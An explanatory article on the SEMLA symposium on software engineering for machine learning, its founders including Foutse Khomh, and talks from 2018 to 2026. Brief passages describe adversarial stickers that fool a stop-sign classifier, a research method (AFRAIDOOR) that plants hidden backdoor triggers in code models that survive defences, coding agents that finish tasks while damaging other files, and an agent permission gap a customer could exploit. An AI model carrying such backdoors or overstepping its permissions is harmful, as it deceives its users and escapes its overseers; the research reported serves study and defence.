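# Foutse Khomh and the SEMLA symposium on software engineering for machine learning

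## What SEMLA is and why it was founded

Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications (SEMLA) is a symposium at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering university in Canada. It brings together researchers and practitioners from software engineering and machine learning. Software engineering is the discipline of specifying, designing, building, testing and maintaining software. Machine learning builds programs by fitting their behaviour to data, whereas a conventional programmer writes that behaviour as rules. Foutse Khomh, a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique, helped to start SEMLA, which first met on 12 and 13 June 2018.

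Khomh earned master's degrees in software engineering and mathematics in Cameroon and a doctorate at Université de Montréal, then worked as a research fellow at Queen's University in Ontario. According to Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts*, he has also designed software in industry, holds a Canada Research Chair in trustworthy intelligent software systems and, as of 2026, directs research and innovation at the university. In 2018, when he was an associate professor, SEMLA's *Organizers* page listed his interests as software maintenance, cloud engineering and software analytics, but not machine learning.

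The organizers planned the first meeting as a two-day working conference with talks, panels and working groups. IVADO, a Montréal data science institute, gave the admission price as $40 to $100 in its event listing, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications (SEMLA)* (2018).

### Learned and coded software

In hand-coded software, a person writes the rules. If a benefits office wants its program to flag anyone who fails to answer a letter within ten days, a programmer writes that condition, and a colleague can read it, object to it, and test it with replies on day nine and day eleven.

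A program that recognizes stop signs in photographs cannot work this way, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a stop sign. Instead, developers collect labelled photographs and run a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) contrasts the two approaches and attributes the frequent inaccuracy of machine learning to training, because the trained program relies on every association in its data, including those nobody could justify.

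This first affects specification, because the engineer has examples and perhaps a target accuracy, but no statement of correct behaviour to build against. Testing is also harder, because every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. The ten-day rule is its own oracle, but for photographs a person must label each test image, and the resulting score covers only images similar to those in the test. A single wrong answer does not prove that anything is broken, since a model with 95 percent accuracy is expected to be wrong once in twenty times.

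Maintenance is harder too. New training data can change a program's behaviour while its code stays the same, and models that use one another's outputs become entangled. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning (2019)*, a study of development teams at Microsoft, is a standard reference on the subject. AI Singapore's *Software engineering for machine learning* explains that improving one model can lower the quality of the whole system, because the other parts have not adjusted to the improvement. For example, a model that sets a car's speed may have learned to allow for the usual mistakes of a sign-reading model. A better sign reader makes different mistakes, which the speed model has not learned to handle.

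These difficulties persist. The publications listed in Khomh's profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, include AIFaultBench, a benchmark of 770 real bugs from 105 AI software repositories. Its developers reproduced 652 of the bugs under recorded conditions. They attribute the difficulty of debugging to interactions among code, models, data, hardware and other parts of the environment.

Researchers use the shorthand SE4ML for software engineering methods applied to systems with machine-learned parts. ML4SE is the reverse, the use of machine learning for software engineering tasks such as predicting which files contain defects. The MASES workshop (2018) invited work in both directions, so others besides the Montréal group wanted the two communities to meet. SEMLA's 2018 posters also covered both directions. One applied software engineering principles to a learning algorithm, and another examined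 statistical models that classify software as defective or sound.

### The 2018 questions, remedies and goals

The organizers presented their reasons on the SEMLA website explicitly as software engineers' concerns. They first asked whether data scientists, machine learning experts and domain specialists have the skills to develop, maintain and extend complex software, and clearly implied that they do not. They argued that an algorithm's implementation matters at least as much as its validation in isolation, because users put the finished software under stress, not the algorithm alone. They concluded that trained software professionals should take over the implementation, in collaboration with the other experts.

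The second question was whether software engineers need intimate knowledge of the algorithm or the domain. The organizers, who were software engineers themselves, acknowledged that an engineer without that knowledge may leave out necessary constraints, write the wrong test cases, or produce software that nobody can extend. People trained in both fields would solve the problem, but the organizers considered them rare. They hoped instead to rely on the techniques that software engineers already use to help mixed teams communicate, though they noted that other professions do not always adopt these techniques.

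The organizers offered no survey or other data for these claims. *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020) later provided some support. Its literature review found growing interest in testing neural networks but little discussion of requirements, software architecture or process, which fits the organizers' view that the work around the algorithm was neglected. The review does not establish whether machine learning experts build worse software than engineers do, which would require comparing actual projects.

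The organizers therefore wanted broader, multidisciplinary training for computer scientists and engineers, in line with market needs, and automated tools to support development and help the various experts communicate. Training can give one person some of both skills, but tools have to help when those skills are still divided among different people.

The SEMLA (2018) announcement listed six topics for discussion:

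- architecture and software design;
- verification and validation of models and data;
- change management;
- evaluation of user experience, and adjustment to it;
- privacy, safety and security;
- ethical concerns.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The distinction matters for one of the founders' examples.

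The organizers also stated four goals, some easier to check than others. The first was to make software engineers more aware of the potential for applying machine learning algorithms. This goal leans towards ML4SE, which is odd given SEMLA's name, and measuring it would require surveys before and after the symposium. The second was exchange between international researchers in the two fields. Programmes record who spoke and where they worked, but not whether anyone changed their practice as a result. The organizers also promised to define open research problems in building usable tools for intelligent systems, and to assemble a foundation of materials for future research. These two goals are easier to check, because anyone can look for a published list of problems and for slides, papers and recordings. Citations can partly show whether other researchers used them.

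The reasoning changed little in the following years. Polytechnique Montréal's notice for the second year, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications (SEMLA)* (2019), repeated that algorithms reach their full potential only once developers implement them in software systems. The organizers still used the opening of the 2018 announcement for SEMLA (2022).

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

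The 2018 announcement cited two cases to show what was at stake, and supported them with the software engineer David Parnas's concerns about machine learning. One case was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to detect fraud by benefit claimants. The organizers put its cost at $47 million, while Charette gave $44.4 million in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

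In August 2017 the agency published its review of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015 that claimants had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 cases, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of them. In another 22,589 cases the computer had started the process and then referred the case to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44 percent of those. In total, they reversed roughly 44,000 of 62,784 cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

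Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, repeats a higher error rate of 93 percent, which seems to come from an earlier batch of 22,427 reviewed decisions. The 85 percent figure is better because it covers the full set. The agency reported that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. A fraud finding carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits. Carr describes garnished wages, foreclosures and bankruptcies, and reports a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs, approved in January 2024.

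The best evidence indicates that MiDAS did not use machine learning to make its fraud decisions. In 2020, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days online, or 14 by post, it recorded intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent. MiDAS had no way to determine intent and followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

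Under one of the worst rules, the agency spread a claimant's wages for a quarter evenly over its thirteen weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, so eight truthful reports of no income would look like lies. The agency attributed 72 percent of its reversals to this practice in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with some staff involvement.

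Michigan also bought analytics software from SAS for a separate fraud detection system, Route Fifty reported in *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013). According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an earlier opinion in the same litigation, the contract called for feeding that system's results into MiDAS. Statistical models may therefore have helped to select some cases, but nothing in the court's account suggests that such a model decided who had committed fraud.

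MiDAS is a weak argument for SE4ML, although the founders were not alone in including it in a discussion of learning machines. The AI Incident Database also lists it, in its *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* entry, and Bloomberg Law blamed "faulty AI" in a 2024 headline. The argument is weak because the software mostly did what the agency had specified, and the specification was wrong. In the terms of SEMLA's second topic, MiDAS could have passed verification and still failed validation. Ordinary software engineering already had remedies for that, and CSG, a consulting firm on the project, had recommended that the computer propose decisions and an examiner review them. MiDAS supports the more general claim that careless engineering of automated decisions can ruin people, with or without a learned component.

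### Altered street signs

The second case does involve machine learning. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made a neural network, a type of learned model, classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed signs from different distances and angles and artificially varied the brightness and position. An optimization procedure then searched for one pattern that would produce the chosen wrong answer across all these images, penalizing large changes and colours a printer could not reproduce. A mask confined the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti.

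The stickers fooled the network in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car, although it had scored 91 percent on its ordinary test set. This illustrates the testing problem, since that respectable score did not measure how the network would handle a sign with a few stickers on it, which any driver would still obey. There was also no faulty line of code to correct.

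The experiment was limited as evidence about cars because the researchers built the classifiers themselves, had full access to their internal workings, and supplied images already cropped to the sign. Years later, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks, including this one, on four commercial vehicle models. Their tests had a related aim, hiding a sign from the car altogether. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, but they succeeded every time against certain functions.

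Much of the explanation seems to lie outside the neural network. Many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must defeat every detection attempt as the car approaches. If the stickers work 90 percent of the time and the system makes ten independent attempts, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, since one success is enough. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less once they took this memory into account.

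This weakens the street-sign case as a warning about cars on the road, but it strengthens the founders' main argument that the software around an algorithm matters at least as much as the algorithm. Here, the surrounding design often determined whether a vulnerable model led to a failure. The 2018 announcement had no example of a learned model that had harmed people. MiDAS had thousands of victims but, as far as the court record shows, did not use a learned model to make its decisions, and the sign classifier, which was a learned model, had harmed nobody.

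### Who founded SEMLA

The 2018 organizers' page lists five people, all at Polytechnique: Bram Adams, Giuliano Antoniol, Jinghui Cheng, Marios Fokaefs and Khomh. The list is alphabetical and doesn't identify a founder or chair. All five worked in software engineering, which Cheng combined with human-computer interaction, and only Adams's biography mentioned machine learning applications. The effort to connect software engineering and machine learning therefore began within software engineering.

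The same five people wrote the report on the first meeting, *Software Engineering for Machine-Learning Applications* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2018), for the magazine *IEEE Software*. Khomh is listed first and Antoniol last, with the other three in alphabetical order between them. The order looks deliberate, and the first author is usually the person who led the writing. Khomh's position is reasonable evidence of a leading part in the report, but only indirect evidence about who had the idea for the symposium.

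The most direct statement of Khomh's role is in two biographies, his Mila profile and his page on the site of MSR, a software engineering conference. Both state that he "initiated and co-organized" SEMLA. The Mila profile says he "co-founded" a training programme and an industry consortium, so "initiated" may claim a more personal role, or it may be loose usage. The profile also credits him with initiating a workshop series on release engineering, whereas the MSR page describes him only as one of that series' organizers. Such biographies are normally based on information from their subject, and neither gives any detail of how SEMLA began.

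The documents best support describing Khomh as a co-founder of SEMLA. His own account makes it plausible that he initiated the symposium, and nothing in the 2018 documents contradicts this, but they do point to shared work. The first SEMLA website ran under the address of the SOCCER laboratory, which Antoniol directed. No document describes Khomh as the sole founder, and his long official Polytechnique biography does not mention SEMLA.

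## What speakers argued at the first symposium in 2018

Slides survive from at least five talks at the first SEMLA, by David Parnas, Paolo Tonella, Lionel Briand, Leandro Minku and Andrian Marcus. They don't record what the speakers added aloud or how the audience responded. They also cover software engineering perspectives better than machine learning ones. Four of the speakers worked mainly in software engineering and Minku worked in both fields, while SEMLA's *Invited Speakers* page also lists machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The technical results predate today's large language models and are now mainly of historical interest.

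### Parnas's case against heuristics

When the organizers announced the symposium, they cited Parnas, who had studied industrial software development since 1969. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) expected AI techniques to make software "even less trustworthy" than it already was, because he saw unscientific thinking and little engineering discipline in AI work. He put aside the fears then in the news, such as killer robots and machines that make people superfluous.

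His main argument was about when programs should use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. Parnas counted machine learning as heuristic because a learned program depends on the data it has collected and may fail in unusual situations. He would allow a heuristic that only picks or orders answers when the specification accepts several, such as a route planner guessing which acceptable route a driver would like to see first. He would also allow one that speeds up a search without changing its result, such as a maze-solving program guessing which corridor to try first, provided it would eventually try the others. A bad guess in these programs may be inconvenient or waste time, but the answer is still correct. A stop-sign classifier meets neither condition, since a wrong guess would make its answer wrong.

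Parnas advised engineers to avoid such problems by changing them. In one of his examples, assemblers on a production line tossed their tools into a box, and assistants fetched the tools when needed. Researchers tried to replace the assistants with robots, but computer vision could not find the right tool in the heap. They then had the robots put the tools away, so that the robots had a record of where each tool was.

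This is good engineering when the engineer controls the surroundings. But a carmaker cannot control where pedestrians walk, and nobody can define a pedestrian exactly enough for a mathematical guarantee. Parnas's conclusions were milder than his rule. He considered AI harmless when a wrong answer is acceptable, as is often the case with a personal assistant, and advised people to "be hesitant" when the answer matters.

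Parnas also argued that AI researchers had become a clique who read, write and meet only among themselves, and so duplicate work and use bad methods where good ones exist. He offered anecdotes without names, about a vision researcher who did not know of progress in signal processing and a neural network that nobody had compared with least squares, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. He thought computer science as a whole was similarly isolated from computer users. He also warned that programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous, and ended his conclusions with "Fear sloppiness, not power."

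### Planning for failure

Tonella (2018), in *The Research Challenges of the ERC Project PRECRIME*, accepted that AI-based systems will misbehave in use, because no team can try every situation before release. He therefore wanted to move much of the testing to after release. PRECRIME, a five-year project due to start in January 2019 with money from the European Research Council, would develop a "self-assessment oracle", a component that estimates how well the system can handle its current situation:

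confidence = (1 − novelty) × (1 − failure probability)

If a car meets a situation with a novelty of 0.5 and an estimated failure probability of 0.1, the confidence is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Low confidence would trigger new tests for that kind of situation, and if the system failed them, another program would try to write a patch.

Tonella's proposed confidence estimate is the strongest reply to Parnas in the surviving slides, because Parnas had said that engineers must know when their product is not trustworthy and tell its users. Parnas could still object that the estimate is itself a heuristic and may be wrong in the strange situations where users most need it. Tonella was presenting a plan that listed the estimate as the project's first challenge, and he had no results yet.

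In *Machine Learning for Software Engineering and Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Minku argued that mistakes will always happen, so the case for using machine learning in life-critical applications depends partly on how many mistakes it makes compared with people. Minku said the case also depends on whether the software complements or replaces people, whether society accepts the risk, and whether engineers can foresee mistakes and prevent drastic outcomes.

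Nobody has a provably correct driving program, so human performance seems the fairer comparison. But that comparison requires reliable error counts for both people and software, and software with a good average can still be dangerously weak in rare conditions. Minku's slides included a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla believed that a white trailer had been hard to see against a bright sky.

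### Briand's search for dangerous scenarios

Engineers who plan for failures still need a test oracle to find them. Developers often have to create oracles by hand for individual tests, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) still described automating this work as an unsolved problem.

Even a simple function can have a bad oracle. In one of Tonella's examples, a function should return the larger of two numbers, but the oracle checks only that the result is at least as large as the first number. Suppose a bug makes the function always return the first number. Given 0 and 1, it returns 0, which is wrong, but the check passes. A further check against the second number would catch the bug. An oracle can also be too strict and reject correct results.

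Tonella asked whether examining software that learns from data still counts as software testing, since a neural network's code can be correct while its learned behaviour is wrong. The fault may then lie in the training data, and the fix may be to retrain the network.

Briand (2018), in *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems*, added that without explicit code or a specification, testers have no obvious way to measure how much of a neural network's behaviour they have tested. His solution to the missing oracle was to use safety properties, which define what must not happen. For example, engineers can agree that a car should not drive into a pedestrian it has detected, even though nobody can state the ideal braking response to every street scene.

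Briand and his collaborators applied this idea to an automated emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect obstacles and requests braking to avoid a collision. They ran it in a physics-based simulator and varied the weather, the road, the speed of the car, and the speed, position and direction of a pedestrian. The simulations took a lot of computing time, so the method had to choose scenarios carefully:

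1. Generate a representative set of scenarios, simulate each one, and label it critical or non-critical.
2. Fit a decision tree to the labelled scenarios. The tree splits them by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or more, into groups that are mostly critical or mostly non-critical.
3. Search inside the critical groups with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that combines and alters existing scenarios and keeps the most promising ones. It judges them by the pedestrian's distance from the camera's field of view, the car's speed at collision, and the probability that the detected object is a pedestrian.
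4. Add the new scenarios to the old ones and refit the tree, then search again or stop.

NSGA-II compares scenarios on three measures without having to combine them into one score. It discards a scenario when another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search guided by the decision tree found 78 percent more distinct critical scenarios than NSGA-II alone.

Briand also showed that the first tree covered 1,200 scenarios, of which 21 percent were critical, and a refined tree covered 3,367, of which 42 percent were critical. The first set represented the whole range of inputs, but the search then took new scenarios from regions that the tree had already marked as critical. The percentages imply that slightly more than half of the 2,167 added scenarios were critical. This sampling would have raised the overall share even if the tree had never improved, so the increase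 does not show that the method became twice as good at finding failures. For the same reason, 42 percent is not the rate at which the braking system fails in traffic. The comparison with plain NSGA-II is better evidence that the tree helped, though it comes from a single braking system.

The tree also gave engineers a readable description of the dangerous conditions. In one critical region, the car travelled faster than 36 km/h and the pedestrian moved slower than 6 km/h, within a certain area and range of directions. Briand suggested that engineers could use these descriptions to debug the system, change its hardware or warn drivers. He acknowledged that the bug might also be in the simulator.

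Briand's method uses machine learning in nearly the way that Parnas permitted. A poor tree can waste time or lead the search away from real dangers, but it cannot make a harmless simulation count as a collision, because the simulator checks every scenario the search proposes. Parnas required a search that either finds a solution or establishes that none exists. Briand's search could not establish that none exists, and he wrote "No guarantees though" in his conclusions.

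His second case study was a car with four assistance features, which can conflict even if each one works correctly. Cruise control may accelerate because the car ahead is far away, while pedestrian protection brakes for someone stepping into the road. An integration component has to resolve the conflict. Briand searched for tests that executed each branch of this component's code, made it ignore or weaken a feature's command, and caused a safety violation. The search favored tests that came closer to such a failure, for example by reducing the minimum distance between the car and a pedestrian.

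This case supports the founders' argument about the software around an algorithm. In later slides, Briand defined a failure as the whole system violating a requirement. Whether a wrong prediction leads to such a failure also depends on countermeasures such as safety monitors.

### Minku on misleading accuracy

Minku's main example was defect prediction, which lets testers focus on the software components most likely to contain bugs. Developers train the predictor on earlier versions of the software, using features such as the number of lines and branches in each component. Most components have no bugs, and this class imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure. In data that Minku cited, a predictor that labeled every component bug-free would be 93.06 percent accurate but find no defects.

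Minku recommended measures that consider each class separately, including the G-mean:

G-mean = √(TP/P × TN/N)

Here P is the number of defective components, and TP is the number of those that the program flags. N is the number of sound components, and TN is the number of those that it does not flag. Out of 10,000 components with the same imbalance, 694 would be defective and 9,306 sound. The program that flags nothing would score 0/694 on the defective components and 9,306/9,306 on the sound ones, so its G-mean would be √(0 × 1) = 0.

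A second program that classified 80 percent of each group correctly would have an accuracy of only 80 percent, but its G-mean would be 0.8 and it would be much more useful. Testers would examine about 2,400 flagged components instead of all 10,000 and find about 555 of the 694 defective ones. More than three quarters of the flagged components would be sound. Minku considered precision, the share of flagged components that are really defective, inadequate for imbalanced data, but a team that pays for every inspection would still want to know it.

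Developers can reduce the problem by changing the training procedure so that both classes get equal attention, or by resampling the data to include more examples of the rare class. Minku wanted most ML4SE studies to examine more closely when an approach works.

The talk then turned to SE4ML. Learned models do badly where their training data has gaps, and they can become outdated when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, a problem called concept drift. Machine learning researchers have methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and adapting to change, but Minku described these as partial solutions and listed ways in which software engineering could help:

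- tests designed around known weaknesses, such as cases close to the boundary between two answers;
- continuous testing, because conditions may change after release;
- requirements that take the weaknesses into account, for example by setting guidelines for data collection;
- architectures that can switch away from machine learning when it is unlikely to perform well;
- better frameworks for interoperability, so that researchers and practitioners can compare methods more easily.

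The switching architecture could use Tonella's confidence estimate directly, handing control to a simpler program or a person when the estimate was low. This would work only if that program or person could handle the situation in the time available, and the slides did not include a design for that.

### Marcus on working across the two fields

In *Challenges in (machine) learning from textual software artifacts*, Marcus (2018) described himself as an average user of machine learning in software engineering. He and his collaborators had studied bug reports, in which users describe faults. A developer needs to know what happened, what the user expected and how to reproduce the problem, but 65 percent of reports did not describe the expected behaviour and 49 percent lacked the steps to reproduce the bug. The team wanted to detect these omissions automatically.

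They tagged 2,900 reports by hand and found 31 recurring ways of describing expected behaviour and 33 of describing steps. They then trained a support vector machine, an established type of classifier, which the language-processing expert Vincent Ng recommended. It outperformed their heuristic approach, but the labelling required expertise, so they could not give the work to an online crowd. The cost of labelling limited where anyone could apply the method. The team also could not derive explanations from the language features the classifier used.

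Marcus's group had sometimes worked without an expert's advice, either copying the technique of an earlier study or trying several and keeping the one with the best results. Marcus compared trying several techniques with what Parnas called a "lazy way" to solve a problem, in which a program learns on the job and nobody analyses the problem first. Marcus's work was partly defensible under Parnas's rules, because his tools assisted developers who could tolerate some failures.

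Marcus said that research across the two fields is very hard in academia. A student needs much longer than a doctorate to become an expert in both. Researchers also disagree about where to publish, because each field recognizes different work. The pressure to publish favours incremental results. A project may contribute something new to software engineering but nothing new to machine learning, so the partners do not get equal credit. The bug-report study seems to be an example, since it gave software engineers a new tool but used a classifier that machine learning researchers already knew well. Marcus added that long-term collaboration is demanding and that researchers eventually find it easier to continue alone.

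This explanation is more useful than Parnas's complaint about cliques because it identifies incentives that universities and journals could change. But it is based on one researcher's experience, and Marcus's list of collaborators shows that working together was possible. He asked machine learning experts for guidance on choosing models, settings and training data. Such guidance would help software engineers even without a lasting partnership.

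### The organizers' report

The four-page report by Khomh and colleagues appeared in an issue of *IEEE Software* that marked fifty years of software engineering. According to its abstract, participants discussed four key challenges: the accuracy of systems built with machine learning, the testing of those systems, industrial applications, and the rift between the machine learning and software engineering communities. The symposium's announcement had also listed privacy and ethics as topics, but the abstract mentions neither.

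The abstract does not explain the rift, so it is unclear whether the organizers blamed closed research circles, as Parnas did, or academic incentives, as Marcus did. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, brought researchers from both fields together in February 2020 to discuss similar problems, and the seminar's summary also called the communities "rather disjoint" (Dagstuhl, 2020).

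## Programmes and participants from 2018 to 2026

SEMLA has held an edition every year since 2018, although the 2020 and 2021 editions consisted only of webinars. The organizers' numbering supports this. IVADO's *DevOps for Machine Learning and other Half-Truths* (2020) advertised part of the third edition, and Hamdaqa's *SEMLA 2025* (2025) invited people to the eighth. The 2021 edition is easy to overlook because it was so small. Polytechnique Montréal's *Online SEMLA 2021* (2021) announced six free lunchtime webinars, and SEMLA (2021) posted abstracts and recordings for all six.

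| Edition | Format | Stated theme | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 June 2018 | Working conference | None | Yoshua Bengio, David Parnas |
| 23–24 May 2019 | Talks, panels, hands-on sessions, posters | None | Thomas Dietterich, Lionel Briand |
| June 2020 | Free webinars, at least five | None | Grady Booch, Christian Kästner |
| 8 June–1 July 2021 | Six free webinars | None | Ben Shneiderman, Grace Lewis |
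| 29–30 October 2022 | In person, streamed | Responsible AI Engineering at Scale | Ipek Ozkaya, Qinghua Lu |
| 9–10 June 2023 | Talks, panels, tutorial, posters | None, but two sessions on "Trustworthy Large-Scale AI" | Miryung Kim, Sumit Gulwani |
| 12–13 June 2024 | In person, streamed | Verification, Validation, and Operations of AI Systems | David Lo, Prem Devanbu |
| 17–19 June 2025 | Two days of talks, one of tutorials and a local meeting | AgentOps and Intelligent Systems | Abhik Roychoudhury, Alexandre Lacoste |
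| 1–3 June 2026 | Industry day, research day, tutorials and a local meeting | Engineering Trustworthy and Cost-Effective AI Multi-Agents | Peter Rigby, Tanja Tajmel |

The 2020 row may be incomplete, because IVADO listed only the webinars still to come on 17 June.

### Speakers by field

The founders wanted to bring two communities together, and the speaker lists provide a rough check on whether they did. The count below covers everyone invited to give a talk or tutorial, but not people who only sat on panels. It classifies speakers by the main research field in their biographies, regardless of employer. Speakers whose biographies describe an industry job but no research count as practitioners. "Other" covers fields such as medicine, fluid mechanics and programming languages.

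| Year | Speakers | Software engineering | Machine learning | Practitioners | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

SEMLA's published biographies for 2018, 2023 and 2026 support three of the rows. The 2019 row is less certain because Polytechnique Montréal's notice listed names without biographies. Biographies from other years settle six of the sixteen cases, and the other ten rest on what the speakers are generally known for.

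Machine learning researchers made up about a fifth of the speakers in all four years. A few people could go in either column. Leandro Minku worked in both fields in 2018, and Maryam Ahmadi, listed as a practitioner in 2023, is a machine learning engineer at a railway company. Counting either one as a machine learning researcher would raise that year's share to only 4 in 15. Machine learning researchers gave two of the four keynotes in 2019, but none in 2023 or 2026.

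More of the machine learning researchers also came from companies. Two of the three in 2018, Bengio and Chris Pal, were professors. All five in 2026 worked for companies, two at ServiceNow and one each at RBC Borealis, Vanguard and Amazon. Andrian Marcus complained in 2018 that academic credit discourages work across the two fields, and company researchers may feel that pressure less. But SEMLA now seems to reach the people who build machine learning products more than the university researchers who develop the methods.

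The labels also don't show a change within software engineering. Only one organizer's biography mentioned machine learning in 2018, but by 2026 nearly all the software engineering speakers worked on AI in some way. Part of the gap between the two fields may therefore have closed because software engineers learned machine learning, without many machine learning researchers learning software engineering. SEMLA's lists are consistent with that explanation but cannot establish that the symposium caused the change.

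An invitation list doesn't show who attended or whether anyone worked together afterwards. SEMLA's published list of 2023 posters gives a little more information about participants. Of its 41 presenters, 38 came from Canadian universities, including 33 from Polytechnique, Queen's or Concordia. The founders had aimed for exchange between international researchers, and they did attract speakers from abroad, but the poster presenters were mostly students and researchers from Quebec and Ontario.

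### From learned components to agents

The 2018 speakers mostly discussed how to test a machine-learning component and what to do when it fails. The 2020 and 2021 webinars focused more on running such components after release. In 2021, Danilo Sato and Arif Wider spoke about continuous delivery, the practice of releasing small software updates often and with automated checks, and how to extend it to models and their data. Grace Lewis covered architecture, including the problem of getting correct answers soon enough to retrain a model whose environment has changed.

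Testing was still on the programme in 2023, when Ettore Merlo of Polytechnique presented a method close to the confidence estimate that Paolo Tonella had proposed five years earlier. The method records how strongly a network's neurons usually respond to the training images. When a new image produces an unusual pattern, it marks the network's answer as doubtful. On a public set of clothing images, discarding the doubtful answers removed up to 70 to 90 percent of the misclassifications. The abstract does not include how many correct answers the method also discarded, which matters a great deal in use.

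In 2023, much of the programme turned to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. Raymond Li of ServiceNow presented BigCode, an open project to build such models for programming, and Sarath Chandar of Polytechnique discussed the models' biases and the difficulty of explaining their answers. All four sessions in the draft programme for SEMLA (2024) dealt with foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

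In his 2024 talk, David Lo showed why engineers who build a programming tool on a code model have to consider the model's size, energy use and security as well as the quality of its code. One of his group's methods, Avatar, made a code model 160 times smaller and cut its energy use by up to 184 times, while its effectiveness fell by 1.67 percent on average. Another, AFRAIDOOR, planted a hidden trigger in a code model, and the attack often survived the defences meant to remove it.

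By 2025 the main subject was agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with other software. Abhik Roychoudhury described AutoCodeRover, an agent for repairing and extending programs. It runs program analysis tools on existing code to infer what the developer intended, then writes a change to match. This partly addresses the missing specifications that had troubled the founders, although the inferred intention can be wrong. The software company SonarSource had bought the university spinoff behind AutoCodeRover in February 2025. The organizers later added cost to the agenda, asking whether people can afford to run agents as well as whether they should trust them (SEMLA, 2026).

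### Three talks from 2026

Peter Rigby, a professor at Concordia who also works at Meta, opened the SEMLA 2026 programme with a talk on Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a fault once it reaches users. Companies often impose a code freeze, blocking nearly all changes during a period when a failure would be especially damaging. Meta used the score to replace broad freezes with decisions about individual changes.

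Suppose 1,000 changes are waiting during a freeze and ten of them would cause a fault. A full freeze stops all ten but also delays 990 harmless changes. If the score places eight of the ten faulty changes among the 100 riskiest, the company can hold back those 100 and release the rest. It then delays only 92 harmless changes but lets two faults through. Whether this is better than a full freeze depends on how much damage the two faults would do.

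This is the defect prediction that Minku discussed in 2018, now applied to single changes with a language model. Minku's warning about accuracy still holds. Rigby also described experiments at Meta that sent the riskiest changes to expert reviewers. Reviews became deeper, with little extra delay. The abstract called the system "remarkably successful" but gave no before-and-after fault rates. Rigby had helped to study the system as a Meta researcher.

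Suhaib Mujahid of Mozilla spoke about Review Helper, an AI code reviewer that Mozilla runs across the code of its Firefox browser. He discussed how seemingly small design decisions about such a tool's scope, signal, filtering and audience add up. For example, if the filter lets through every possible bug, developers will get so many false alarms that they ignore the tool, but if it lets through only near-certain bugs, the tool will miss many others. Measuring how well the filter works again raises the test oracle problem, because somebody first has to decide which of the tool's comments were right.

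Nafiseh Kahani of Carleton University addressed systems in which several agents share the work. Testers usually check whether the system completed its task. A shop might have one agent that reads customers' emails, another that checks their orders and a third that issues refunds. If a tester requests a legitimate refund and the money arrives, the test passes. It would also pass if the email agent could issue refunds itself without anyone checking the order, which a dishonest customer could exploit.

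Kahani therefore proposed to evaluate the system's structure: which agents a task can reach, which tools each agent can use, where its permissions end, and how agents delegate work to one another. This offers a measure of test coverage, which Briand had found missing for neural networks. Engineers can often list the connections between agents and count how many their tests have used, but they still cannot do the same for the model inside each agent. Kahani described the approach in an abstract that included no results.

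### ML4SE and SE4ML in the same programme

Judging by titles and abstracts, about eight of the 25 talks and tutorials in 2026 covered AI as a tool for software work (ML4SE), and about ten covered the engineering of AI systems. The remaining seven were on other topics, including robotics, banking and education. ML4SE is therefore a large part of SEMLA despite the symposium's name. The first of the founders' goals already tended toward ML4SE, and in 2022 the organizers gave "SE for AI" and "AI for SE" a session each.

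By 2026 the two directions were harder to separate, because coding agents apply machine learning to software engineering, while testing them applies software engineering to machine learning. Wuyang Dai, a master's student at York University, presented one way to test these agents. Dai's group collected reports of real failures by coding agents, extracted recurring patterns, and combined these into new multi-step tasks. The group then checked what each agent did during the task and which files it changed, since an agent can complete the requested task and still damage something else.

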